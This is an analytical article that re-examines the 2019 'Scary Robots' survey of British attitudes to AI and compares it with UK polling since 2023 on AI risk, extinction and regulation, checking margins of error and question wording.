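# The 2019 "Scary Robots" survey of British attitudes to AI, compared with polling since 2023

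## What the 2019 survey asked and found

*Scary Robots* (2019), by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal, reported how 1,078 people in the UK responded to eight common stories about artificial intelligence (AI), four hopeful and four fearful. For six of the eight, more people felt concerned than excited. The title repeats a phrase one respondent used to describe AI.

The study, called here the 2019 survey, predates ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, so it is a natural starting point for asking how far British opinion has moved since. But it is hard to compare with later polling, because nobody seems to have put its questions to a new sample, and pollsters since 2023 have often asked about matters it didn't cover, such as regulation and human extinction.

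### Who ran it, and when

Cave and Dihal worked at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a University of Cambridge centre that studies the effects of AI. Cave was its executive director. In the interview *AI: what's the worst that could happen?*, Harry Armstrong introduced Cave as a writer, philosopher and former diplomat. Coughlan worked at the BBC.

The researchers suspected that people had the wrong idea about AI. A House of Lords committee had complained in 2018 that many hopes and fears about it were "out of kilter with reality". The centre had also run four workshops with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) described the harms that participants thought misplaced hopes and fears could cause. Inflated hopes could feed a bubble of hype and damage public confidence when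 it burst. False fears could draw attention away from existing problems, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, and could push politicians into heavy regulation or put people off useful technology. The workshops could not show how many people held these hopes and fears.

Cave and colleagues do not say when they ran the survey, but it was most likely in 2018. They presented the paper in January 2019, at a conference on AI, ethics and society. They had probably begun writing it by 5 November 2018, the date its reference list gives for their visits to several web pages. They also compared their sample with 2017 figures on device ownership from Ofcom, the communications regulator. A 2018 survey date would make the gap between this survey and any later one perhaps a year longer than the paper's 2019 date suggests.

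### The sample and its margin of error

The market research company GfK managed an online panel for the BBC, with more than 20,000 members chosen to resemble the UK population in geography and key demographics. Every member received an invitation to the survey, and about one in twenty (1,078 people) completed it. The researchers then weighted the answers.

Weighting corrects a sample that has too many people from one group and too few from another. If people aged 16 to 34 make up 30% of the population but only 15% of those who answer, each of them counts twice (30 divided by 15), and members of over-represented groups count for less than one person. Pollsters usually need to match several characteristics, so they adjust for each in turn and repeat the cycle until all of them fit. This is called rim weighting. Ofcom's *BBC's Response to Covid Technical Report* (2021) documents a 2021 survey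 for which the pollster Yonder used it. Cave and colleagues do not describe their own method, but any weighting method corrects only the proportions between groups. If the young people who join online panels are keener on technology than other young people, counting them twice makes that error larger.

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by luck. The usual measure of this is the margin of error at 95% confidence:

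margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share who gave a given answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of people who answered. About 95% of random samples would give a share within this margin of the true one. The margin is widest when p is one half. With n = 1,078, that gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,078), or 0.030, which is plus or minus 3 percentage points. For a share of 8%, the margin falls to about 1.6 points. When two surveys are compared, both have sampling error, so results from two samples of this size need to differ by a little over 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

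The margin-of-error formula strictly applies only to random samples. Some panels come close to that. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a November 2024 survey that used a probability-based panel, which recruits people by random selection. Cave and colleagues don't say that GfK's panel was recruited this way, and weighting usually widens the margin somewhat, so the three-point margin is best read as a minimum.

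Few respondents were afraid of technology in general. Only 1% chose "technology scares me" as the statement that best described technology's role in their lives, and some 78% owned a smartphone.

### Eight statements in four pairs

The statements came from earlier work on fiction and futurism. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal reviewed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. They argue that whether people feel in control separates the hope from the fear. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal said the two go together because a machine able to fulfil such hopes would need humanlike qualities, and those qualities would also leave it free not to fulfil them.

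The first pair concerns the body. The hope, Immortality, was worded as "AI might revolutionise medicine, treatment and drugs so that we could live forever", and the fear, Inhumanity, as "AI might enhance our bodies so much that we become more machine than human".

The second pair, Ease and Obsolescence, concerns work. For Ease, respondents read that AI "might make our day-to-day lives easier" because "we could ask computers ...". For Obsolescence, they read in a single sentence that AI "might mean we become over reliant on machines" and "replace the need for ...".

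The third pair is about company and pleasure. Gratification was the prospect that AI "might become the perfect friend", ready to listen whenever we need it and to meet our every desire. Alienation was the prospect that AI might meet all our desires so well "that we prefer AI interaction to human interaction".

The last pair is about power. The Dominance statement was "AI might help strengthen our military power because it could provide smarter weapons", and the Uprising statement was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us". In the theory, the two belong together because a people's own weapons might turn on them. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024), a later study of opinion on Twitter, borrows the scheme and uses this pair for military uses of AI. But the Uprising statement doesn't mention weapons, so a respondent could just as well have thought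 of office software.

Respondents first said whether they had heard of AI, answered an open question about how they would describe it to a friend, and received a short definition. They then saw the eight statements separately and in random order, with nothing to mark them as pairs or as good or bad. They said which statements they had come across in the media or in conversation, how they felt about each, how likely they thought each was to come true, and whether they expected it to affect them personally in their lifetime.

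### The results

Respondents rated their feelings on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Cave and colleagues counted scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement, and they divided the likelihood scale at the same points. The table lists the percentages in order of concern.

| Narrative | Type | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
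| Obsolescence | Fear | 55 | 51 | 8 | 35 | 12 |
| Alienation | Fear | 20 | 51 | 8 | 18 | 25 |
| Uprising | Fear | 44 | 45 | 7 | 30 | 16 |
| Inhumanity | Fear | 13 | 38 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Dominance | Hope | 30 | 34 | 17 | 42 | 7 |
| Gratification | Hope | 16 | 30 | 11 | 18 | 26 |
| Immortality | Hope | 19 | 21 | 25 | 19 | 28 |
| Ease | Hope | 53 | 13 | 29 | 48 | 5 |

Averaged over the eight statements, concern was 35% and excitement was 14%. Most of that gap comes from the four fears, as one would expect, but concern slightly exceeded excitement even for the four hopes, at about 25% against 21%.

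Uprising is the most relevant statement for comparison with later polls about dangerous AI. It was the third best known of the eight statements, and more men than women had heard of it (48% against 39%). More respondents were concerned about it (45%) than thought it likely (30%), and only 20% to 23% of each age group expected it to affect them in their lifetime. Ease was the only statement that more than half of every age group expected to affect them personally.

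The survey put concern and excitement at opposite ends of a single scale, so respondents who felt both strongly had to choose a number in the middle, as did those who felt little of either. Depending on the statement, between 41% and 59% of respondents fell outside both extremes, and the results do not show how many of them had mixed feelings and how many were indifferent.

Most of the sample (85%) said they had heard of AI, but knowing a lot about it was rarer. In April 2019 the government's business department (BEIS) asked 2,467 people in Great Britain about AI. In its *AI PR survey* (2019), 63% said they knew something about AI, but only 12% said they knew a lot.

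### Where the paper's claims outrun its numbers

Several statements in the paper are stronger than its tables support. Cave and colleagues write that "most respondents" thought four narratives (Ease, Dominance, Obsolescence and Uprising) likely to come true. More people called these narratives likely than unlikely, but none reached 50%. In the conclusion, they also write that a "majority" saw downsides even in utopian portrayals, although Dominance, the hopeful narrative that caused the most concern, worried only 34%. Only Obsolescence and Alienation had a majority concerned, at 51%, which is within the margin of error of half.

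The published shares support the claim that six of the eight statements drew more concern than excitement. Gratification is the doubtful case, because 30% were concerned and 11% excited, yet its average score was 6, on the excited side of the scale's midpoint of 5.5. This is possible if most of the remaining 59% chose 6 or 7. The average of 7 for Immortality is harder to believe. If the concerned 21% averaged 2 and the excited 25% averaged 9, the other 54% would have to average 7.1 for the overall mean to reach even 6.5, which rounds up to 7, but nobody in that group could score above 7. The printed averages can't all be medians either, because Alienation has a printed score of 4 although 51% scored it 3 or below. The shares look safer to use, though without the raw data nobody outside the project can be sure which column is wrong.

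According to the abstract, 42% of respondents gave a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Both figures are shares of the 622 people who answered the open question. If people who didn't answer are counted as having given neither response, the shares of the full sample are about 24% and 14%. The 25% are people who mentioned robots, and they did not necessarily believe that AI means robots. The 7.7% who expressed anxiety without prompting, with words like "creepy", are probably also a share of the 622, or about 48 people.

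Cave and colleagues do not say which respondents the percentages in their main tables are based on. They report that some 11% of the sample had not heard of AI, that another 4% did not know whether they had, and that neither group was asked any further questions, which leaves about 916 people. But they also write that all participants saw the eight narratives. If the tables cover only the 916, the 51% concerned about Obsolescence are about 43% of the whole sample, and the 45% concerned about Uprising are about 38%. A later poll that put its question to everybody could then differ from this one by several points even if nobody's views had changed.

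The paper describes its results as those with a p-value of "0.05 or higher". This is a harmless error for "0.05 or lower", as the explanation that follows it makes clear. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if chance alone were at work, so a significant result is one with a low p-value.

The overlap between two of the fears is more serious, and Cave and colleagues admit it. They intended Obsolescence to be about jobs and Alienation to be about personal relationships, but by an oversight the Obsolescence statement covered "jobs, relationships and socialising". Respondents reported identical levels of concern and excitement for the two. They did distinguish them in other ways, since Obsolescence was far better known and twice as many thought it likely. But it is impossible to work out how much of its 51% is worry about employment, so it is a poor baseline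 for later questions about AI and jobs.

### Do the hopes contain the fears?

Cave and colleagues read the results as some support for the theory of pairs. They argue that people had heard of each hope about as often as the fear paired with it, and that respondents found two of the hopes more worrying than exciting. They suggest that people see a single scenario behind both the hope and the fear, and respond according to their predispositions, however it is framed.

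The second observation is stronger evidence than the similarity in recognition. The perfect friend of Gratification sounds wholly pleasant, yet 30% were concerned by it, which suggests that they saw a problem the wording did not mention. Recognition of Uprising and Dominance, which the theory pairs, differed by 14 points. Recognition of Alienation was closer to that of Immortality, which the theory does not link to it, than to that of its partner, Gratification. A simpler explanation for the similarity would be that people had heard more about automation than about bodily enhancement or artificial friends.

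The figures in the table contradict the suggestion that framing hardly matters. Concern was 38 points higher for Obsolescence than for Ease, 21 points higher for Alienation than for Gratification, 17 points higher for Inhumanity than for Immortality, and 11 points higher for Uprising than for Dominance. If each pair describes the same underlying scenario, the wording shifted concern by more than most trends in opinion would in several years. If the scenarios differ, there is less reason to treat them as pairs.

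### Feeling powerless

In the last part of the survey, respondents rated how much they agreed that they felt able to influence AI's future development, and 61.8% disagreed. Their ratings did not differ according to whether they had heard of any particular narrative. Those who disagreed could explain why in their own words.

Some older people said nobody would listen to them, or that AI was for the young. Others thought the technology would develop whatever anyone did. About 30% said nobody asked for their views ("Who is going to ask me?"), and a similar share felt excluded because they lacked the expertise. Respondents who named someone in control pointed to companies, researchers and government, though several thought government was too weak to restrain the people building AI.

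These answers fit the idea in *Hopes and Fears* that control separates a hope from a fear, but they do not test it. Cave and colleagues do not report whether the people who felt powerless were also more concerned, and they do not compare AI with other industries. They remark that it is hardly surprising that most individuals feel unable to influence a large, technical industry.

### No question on extinction or regulation

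No question in the survey mentioned human extinction. The closest was the Uprising statement, which only described computers becoming "more powerful than us". The Royal Society write-up, to which Cave and Dihal contributed, had listed AI "enslaving or destroying humans" among the extreme fears, but the statement mentions neither. Someone might worry about powerful computers because of surveillance, lost jobs or dependence on a few companies, without thinking of extinction, so the 45% who were concerned did not necessarily fear for the survival of the species. Pollsters had already raised the subject by then. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* reported that 36% of respondents in a 2016 survey for the British Science Association saw robots and AI as a threat to the future of humanity.

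No question mentioned regulation, although fear of misguided regulation was one reason for the survey. The statement about influence is about whether the respondent personally can affect AI. Someone who disagrees with it might want strict laws, want no laws, or never have thought about the matter.

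## Questions repeated over the years

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters must ask a new sample of the same population the same question. If they compare answers to different questions, they can't separate a real change from the effect of the wording. The paired statements in the 2019 survey suggest that this effect can be large. A tracker is a survey that repeats its questions at intervals.

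Few polls have repeated the same questions about AI over the years. When the research publication Our World in Data looked at American attitudes, it found few sources with comparable figures over time, including two series from the polling company YouGov. Britain has a handful of such series. The oldest British question about AI with a published trend seems to date from 2016. Its next published figure is from 2022, so the 2019 survey falls between the two.

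The same question can bring different things to mind in different years. NatCen's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out that ChatGPT and its rivals have let people interact with AI directly since the end of 2022. Respondents may therefore have pictured a robot in 2016 and a chatbot in 2023.

### Likely causes of human extinction

YouGov has asked adults in Great Britain which threats are most likely to cause human extinction, letting them choose up to three from a list. YouGov (2022) offered ten threats to 1,747 people on 21–23 January 2022, and 7% chose "robots / artificial intelligence", up from 5% in 2016. AI was level with solar flares and well behind the bees dying out (16%). By mid-2023, the share choosing AI had reached 17%, still far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%) (YouGov, 2023).

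To judge whether the 10-point rise could be luck, one needs the sampling error of both polls:

margin of error on a change = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

Here p₁ and n₁ are the share and sample size in the first poll, and p₂ and n₂ are those in the second. YouGov's article does not give the 2023 sample size. If it was 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 1,747 + 0.17 × 0.83 / 1,000), or about 2.6 points. The rise is almost four times that. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if the 2023 sample was about 55 people or fewer.

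The earlier rise, from 5% to 7%, is much less certain. If there were 1,000 respondents in 2016, the margin of error would be 1.8 points, and rounding could make a rise of little more than 1 point look like 2.

YouGov's article dates the 7% to February 2022 and describes AI as the only threat on the list to have gained since then. But the share choosing nuclear war also rose, from 43% in the January 2022 tables to 55% in 2023. Perhaps YouGov ran a second poll in late February, around the time Russia invaded Ukraine, when more people may already have been choosing nuclear war. The figure for AI is 7% either way, so its trend is the same.

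Respondents could pick only three threats, so their answers show which threats worried them most, not how worried they were about each. Someone who had grown more afraid of AI but feared nuclear war, climate change and pandemics more would still have left it out. The figures are far higher when a question names only AI. In December 2025, 75% told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity.

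More people named AI as a possible cause of extinction, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

The same polls asked whether the government should be developing "realistic contingency plans" for each threat. For robots and AI, support rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. Between January 2022 and 2023, support rose by 21 points for AI, but only 9 for nuclear war, 5 for asteroids, 3 each for pandemics and seismic events, and 1 for climate change. Unlike responses to the extinction list, support for AI planning had also risen substantially before ChatGPT existed. In January 2022, about 24% had no view on planning for AI, so much of the later rise could have come from people forming a view.

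YouGov does not seem to have published later results for the list. In September 2026 it asked whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, but that question covers only one threat, so its results can't extend the series.

Some evidence suggests that opinion settled after the jump. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published during the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, 18% said their first thought about AI concerned risks to humanity's survival, compared with 17% in May. YouGov found that answers to every question in the survey had stayed much the same for six months, despite headlines about extinction over the summer. At the time, 35% were pessimistic about AI's impact, 35% neutral and 16% optimistic.

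### The government's tracker, 2021 to 2024

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, started a larger tracker in December 2021. The CDEI was later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its report *Monitoring how public attitudes towards data and AI vary over time* (2022) says the CDEI started the tracker because organisations won't invest in data-driven technology without public trust.

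The tracker has had four waves, from CDEI's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022) to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). In each wave, more than 4,000 UK adults took the survey online, with quotas to match the population, and about 200 people who rarely use digital technology took it by telephone. The table covers the online samples. The last three rows show how many people typed each word when asked for one word that represented how they felt about AI.

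| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online interviews | Nov–Dec 2021 | June–July 2022 | Aug 2023 | July–Aug 2024 |
| Sample | 4,250 | 4,320 | 4,225 | 4,947 |
| Had heard of AI (%) | 90 | 89 | 95 | 96 |
| Could explain it at least partly (%) | 63 | 57 | 66 | 71 |
| "Scary" (people) | – | 292 | – | 444 |
| "Worried" (people) | – | 171 | – | 289 |
| "Robot" (people) | – | 228 | 151 | 103 |

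The 63% for wave 1 is the 50% who could explain AI partly plus the 13% who could explain it in detail, both from CDEI's wave 2 report, also called *Public attitudes to data and AI*. The report describes the first group as able to give "at least" a partial explanation, which would mean that adding the two counts some people twice. But the same sum for wave 2 (46% plus 10%) comes within a point of the 57% that DSIT later published, and the wave 3 figures in UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI* (54% plus 12%) match DSIT's 66%.

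The fall from 63% to 57% between the first two waves is odd, because it is about three times the sampling error and people's knowledge of what AI is doesn't usually decline in seven months. More likely, the panel included different people, or people were in a different mood when they judged their own knowledge. The fall suggests that this tracker can shift by several points without any real change in the public, so smaller movements deserve some caution.

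Respondents who had heard of AI rated its overall impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). In CDEI's wave 3 report, 25% gave a score of 0 to 3, 58% gave 4 to 7 and 14% gave 8 or more. The share giving 0 to 3 had risen from 20% a year earlier. With about 4,000 people in each wave, the margin of error on that change is roughly 1.8 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. But the rise is slightly smaller than the unexplained fall in self-reported knowledge.

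DSIT's published percentages for waves 3 and 4 cannot show whether opinion became more positive, more negative or stayed the same, because DSIT grouped the scores differently in each wave. In wave 4 it began counting 6 and 7 as positive and 4 as negative, which left only 5 as neutral. The reported positive share tripled within a year, to 43% in 2024, with 33% negative. DSIT also began asking about the effect on respondents personally as well as on society, and putting the question to the whole online sample, including the few who had never heard of AI.

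Questions about particular areas of life give a better idea of that year. The share expecting AI to improve healthcare for them and their families fell from 57% in 2022 to 51% in 2023, then stayed at 52% in 2024. The share expecting it to harm job opportunities for people like them fell from 43% in 2023 to 40% in 2024. That fall is larger than the margin of error of about 2 points, so worry about jobs may have eased a little.

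The word counts are harder to use, since the samples differ in size and not everybody gave a usable answer. Mentions of "scary" rose by 52%, but the online sample was 15% larger. The share of everyone interviewed online who said "scary" rose from 6.8% in 2022 to 9.0% in 2024, with a margin of about 1.1 points. "Worried" rose from 4.0% to 5.8%, while "robot" fell from 5.3% to 2.1%. DSIT suggests that the public had moved on from "sensationalist conceptions" of AI towards a more realistic understanding, but if so, this did not make people less afraid.

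The rise was seven times as large among people interviewed by telephone as among those surveyed online. Of the telephone respondents who had heard of AI, the share expecting it to have a negative effect on society rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. Each figure is based on fewer than 160 people and has a margin of error of about 8 points. The small samples may not fully explain the difference, and the interviewers may have reached different kinds of people in the second year.

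We can learn little from the tracker about how much regulation people want. DSIT asked people to choose up to three areas that governments should manage carefully, and the leading answers barely changed between 2023 and 2024: healthcare (29% both times), the military (27%, then 26%), and banking and finance (25% both times). Fewer people chose healthcare, policing and social care than in 2022, which DSIT reads as a possible sign of growing confidence in how those services govern AI. This is weak evidence, because people limited to three choices may drop one area only because they have become more worried about another, such as banking.

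The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute repeated a question about regulation in their surveys *How do people feel about AI?*. In the winter of 2022–23, 62% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and in late 2024, 72% did. Both samples had more than 3,000 people, so the margin of error on this 10-point change is a little over 2 points. This is the clearest sign in any British series of growing demand for regulation, although people who would be more comfortable with laws in place do not necessarily want stricter ones.

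DSIT does not appear to have published a fifth wave of its tracker. It has instead started a Public Engagement Survey, with a first round from November 2025 to March 2026, but this can't continue the old series. The new survey is open to people aged 16 or over, according to DSIT's 2025–26 questionnaire, while the tracker interviewed adults aged 18 and over. Verian runs the new survey, whereas Savanta ran wave 4 of the tracker. Researchers now invite people to answer online and offer a paper version to those who can't or would rather not, a format DSIT calls push-to-web. The tracker drew its main sample from people who already did surveys online. Even if DSIT repeated a question word for word, the new method could change the result. DSIT plans time series only from the survey's later years.

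### The rise since 2024

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) has the best-sampled series on AI, and it covers the period after the government's tracker stopped. In June 2026 it invited people from 8,710 households in Great Britain, picked at random from those who had answered its earlier surveys, and 3,510 people replied. ONS (2026) found that 38% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 13% thought it had more benefits, and 43% thought the two were equal. The share who saw more risks had been 26% in November 2023 and 25% in August 2024. The 13-point rise since August 2024 would have a margin of error of about 3 points even if only 1,000 people had answered the survey that month.

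Some of those people may previously have had no opinion, since "don't know" answers fell from 10% to 5% over the same period. But that accounts for at most 5 of the 13 points. The rest must have come, on balance, from people who would once have said the risks and benefits were equal or the benefits were greater.

The ONS also asked whether people agreed that AI would benefit them. The share who disagreed rose from 14% in November 2023 to 20% in August 2025 and 27% in June 2026. Over the same period, the share who agreed hardly changed, going from 38% to 36%, while the share who neither agreed nor disagreed fell from 47% to 37%.

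ONS shows respondents a short definition of AI before these questions and has changed it several times. It added self-driving vehicles to the examples in November 2024, and in August 2025 it added that AI can perform human tasks "independently". Either change might make AI sound riskier. But ONS (2025), whose interviews began on 6 August 2025, used the same definition as the June 2026 survey, so a change in the definition can't explain the last 7-point rise in disagreement.

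When ONS asked respondents how AI could harm their own lives, 81% chose difficulty in telling whether news is fake, 77% the use of personal data without consent, and 63% cybercrime, so they weren't necessarily thinking of powerful machines. Nearly half of those under 50 thought AI could put their job at risk. The share naming employment in general as an important issue also rose from 31% to 54% in the two years to June 2026. Anxiety about work may therefore have contributed to the rise in anxiety about AI, or the other way round. Women were more likely than men to see more risks than benefits (42% against 34%), but age made no difference.

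Ipsos (2026) found a similar shift. The polling company reported in September that 35% of Britons thought AI was having a positive impact on the world, down 7 points on 2025, while 49% disagreed, up 8. Ipsos has also asked since 1997, without mentioning AI, whether people fear that technical progress "is destroying our lives". Agreement has doubled since 2013 to 62%, up 7 points in a year and the highest on record. If a general unease about technology was growing for years before ChatGPT, some of the recent worry about AI is probably part of that unease.

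In the same month, after a week of public warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Polls taken at such moments can catch a temporary reaction to the news. The ONS survey partly avoids this problem because its interviews ran for almost four weeks in June.

### When opinion moved, and by how much

The table gives the changes in percentage points, grouped by period.

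| Question | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 | Up to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI a likely cause of extinction (YouGov) | +10 | – | – |
| Government should plan for AI threats (YouGov) | +21 | – | – |
| Negative effect on society (CDEI) | +5 | – | – |
| Positive effect on healthcare (DSIT) | −6 | +1 | – |
| Negative effect on job opportunities (DSIT) | – | −3 | – |
| More risks than benefits (ONS) | – | −1 | +13 (from 2024) |
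| Disagree that AI will benefit them (ONS) | – | – | +7 (from 2025) |
| Positive impact on the world (Ipsos) | – | – | −7 (from 2025) |

The timing is fairly similar across the series. Worry grew between 2022 and the summer of 2023, levelled off for about a year, and then grew again. The second rise had probably begun by August 2025, and it seems to have sped up. The share of people who disagreed that AI would benefit them personally rose by 6 points in the 21 months to August 2025, and by 7 in the next ten months. No single question covers both rises, so they can't be added together or compared in size.

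The two surveys agree much less on the size of the change. Over roughly the same months, support for contingency plans rose 21 points in YouGov's polling, while pessimism about AI's effect on society rose only 5 points in CDEI's. Respondents give up nothing by supporting contingency plans, and they can do so while still expecting AI to do more good than harm. CDEI also counted only scores of 3 or below as negative, so someone whose score fell from 7 to 4 would not have been counted as pessimistic.

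ONS and Ipsos also got different results on optimism. The share expecting to benefit personally barely changed in the ONS series, while the share telling Ipsos that AI was good for the world fell by 7 points in a year. These results could both be right if people still find AI useful themselves but have grown more doubtful about its effect on everyone else.

The 2019 survey came before both rises. Opinion on extinction had probably changed little by then, since the share choosing AI was 5% in 2016 and only 7% in early 2022. But support for contingency plans rose by 16 points over the same period, and nobody knows how much of that increase came before the survey.

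## Single polls on extinction and regulation since 2023

Since 2023 pollsters have asked Britons about human extinction and regulation, which the 2019 survey did not cover. They have asked most of these questions only once, so the answers don't show whether opinion has changed. The share of people who seem to fear that AI could threaten or destroy humanity ranges from 9% to 75%, depending on the question.

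### Open, list and direct questions

In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to list, in their own words, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They ran the survey for Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, between 31 July and 2 August 2024. They used a language model to sort the answers into categories and checked the results by hand. After weighting, they estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI or robots. Far more would name climate change (58%), nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) or pandemics (37%).

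When YouGov offered people a list of threats in 2023, 17% chose AI, compared with the 9% who named it in answer to Elsey and Moss's open question. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error on the 9% is only about 1.5 points. It can't be due to the number of answers people gave either. About 90% of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave exactly three answers, while YouGov's percentages suggest that most people picked two. Fewer answers per person should lower the figure for every threat on YouGov's list. Climate change was lower, at 38%, but AI was higher. AI made up roughly 3% of all the answers to the open question and 8% or 9% of the choices from YouGov's list.

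Elsey and Moss suggest two possible reasons. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and the list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. Either way, an open question measures what comes to mind first. Oddly, Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to mention AI. This may be only because respondents could give just three answers and fewer Reform UK voters used one on climate change.

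The 75% comes from a YouGov poll on 4 December 2025, which asked 1,287 UK adults directly how concerned they were about the possibility that AI could eventually threaten humanity. Of these, 29% were very concerned, 45% were somewhat concerned, and 20% were not very or not at all concerned. Respondents could say they were concerned without ranking AI above other risks such as nuclear war, and they could take a "threat to humanity" to include mass unemployment or a loss of freedom as well as extinction.

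The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of an American YouGov poll, one commenter objected that such questions don't specify whether respondents should factor in how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might still be very concerned, because the outcome would be so bad. The 29% who were very concerned are probably a better guide to serious worry than the full 75%, though they may include such people too.

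The repeated questions show no swings as large as the differences between these three results. If the three results were a trend, fear of AI would have halved between 2023 and 2024 and then risen eightfold by the end of 2025.

### How likely people think extinction is

Asking people for a probability avoids the ambiguity of asking how concerned they are. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reported a survey of 2,000 UK adults that the research company Public First ran in March 2023. Around half thought the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction within a hundred years was below 1%, but 21% put it at 10% or more.

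A year later, Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) found that 24% saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction, but this time the question was about superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any human. If both samples had 2,000 people, the margin of error on the 3-point difference between the two polls is about 2.6 points, and the new wording could easily account for the rest.

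Taking these probabilities literally would be a mistake. In the same survey, about 14% of respondents gave an asteroid a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a century, which is vastly more than the real risk. The ranking is more believable, with AI above asteroids and about 10 points below climate change.

On 10 September 2026 YouGov asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question doesn't depend on what people mean by concern, but "realistic" is ambiguous too, because someone who sees a 2% chance could reasonably choose either answer.

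The table puts the British results in order of size. The fourth and fifth rows come from further questions in the Public First surveys.

| Poll | What respondents had to do to be counted | % |
|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, 2024 | Name AI, unprompted, among three likely causes of extinction | 9 |
| YouGov, 2023 | Pick AI from a list as one of up to three likely causes | 17 |
| Dupont and colleagues, 2023 | Put the chance of extinction from AI within 100 years at 10% or more | 21 |
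| Dupont and colleagues, 2023 | Call AI trying to take over or destroy civilisation an important risk | 29 |
| Dupont and colleagues, 2024 | Expect a superintelligence, if one existed, to try to destroy civilisation | 38 |
| YouGov, December 2025 | Be at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten humanity | 75 |

The 2019 survey's figure for Uprising, 45% concerned, does not fit naturally into this order. The survey asked a direct question, as YouGov did in December 2025, but the scales and wording differ too much to compare the two figures.

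### ControlAI's polls on regulation

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on superintelligence, has commissioned at least two British polls from YouGov. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) gives results from 18–19 October 2023, shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit. In that poll, 78% supported a global watchdog for AI and 8% opposed it. While 74% agreed that policy should aim to prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities, 60% thought it should prevent this outright. An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI also had 60% support.

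The second poll, in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), covered 2,344 adults on 16–17 January 2025. Again, 60% backed prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. The most popular measure, with 87% support, was what ControlAI calls "a safety regime for AI development". That could mean anything from proof of safety before release to a duty to publish test results, and few people would oppose safety in the abstract. A licensing regime, a more definite proposal, had 71% support.

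Three proposals appeared in similar form in both polls.

| Proposal | October 2023 (%) | January 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ban smarter-than-human AI | 60 (by international treaty) | 60 (by prohibition) |
| Oversee large-scale computing | 74 (register large training runs) | 76 (monitor large computing clusters) |
| Hold companies liable for harm | 79 | 82 |

The wording changed too much for this to count as a tracker, but the results show no sign of a large shift. That fits the repeated questions, in which worry stopped rising for a time after the summer of 2023. It doesn't contradict the growing demand for regulation that the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes found, because their first survey came before much of the earlier rise in worry. In March 2026 ControlAI still called the January 2025 poll its latest, so its polling with YouGov doesn't seem to cover most of the recent rise.

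ControlAI wants these laws and chose the questions, which could have biased the results. YouGov found the respondents and weighted the answers, so it's unlikely that ControlAI's supporters filled the sample. But YouGov's fieldwork doesn't protect against leading questions, which can sway even a representative sample.

People may have been agreeing with anything that sounded cautious. In 2023 they supported every regulation that ControlAI proposed. That included making companies register large training runs, which 74% backed and only 18% had no view on, although few can have known what a training run was. ControlAI takes this as a sign of how strong the support is, but it could equally mean that many people hadn't thought about the details.

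### What other pollsters found

The best check on ControlAI's figures is a poll with questions written by somebody else. In 2024 Dupont and colleagues found that 70% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for bad outcomes, 68% wanted an intergovernmental organisation to monitor AI safety, and 63% wanted somebody to track data centres and advanced chips. Each figure is 9 to 11 points below the nearest result in ControlAI's 2023 poll. Public First also let respondents answer that a policy wasn't necessary yet but might be later, which probably explains some of the gap.

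ControlAI's choice of questions may have added about 10 points to support, which isn't enough to turn a minority into a majority on any of these policies. The effect matters more for the proposed ban on smarter-than-human AI, where support would fall from 60% to about half the public. That is close to the 51% who told Public First that trying to create a superintelligence was a bad idea (21% thought it was a good one).

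The two polls' results differed more on slowing AI down. In ControlAI's poll, 57% supported slowing the increase in AI's capabilities and 24% opposed it. Public First offered three speeds, and 40% chose slower, 35% chose today's pace and 10% chose faster. Many people seem to support a slowdown when the only alternative is to oppose it, but to be content with the present pace when that is an option.

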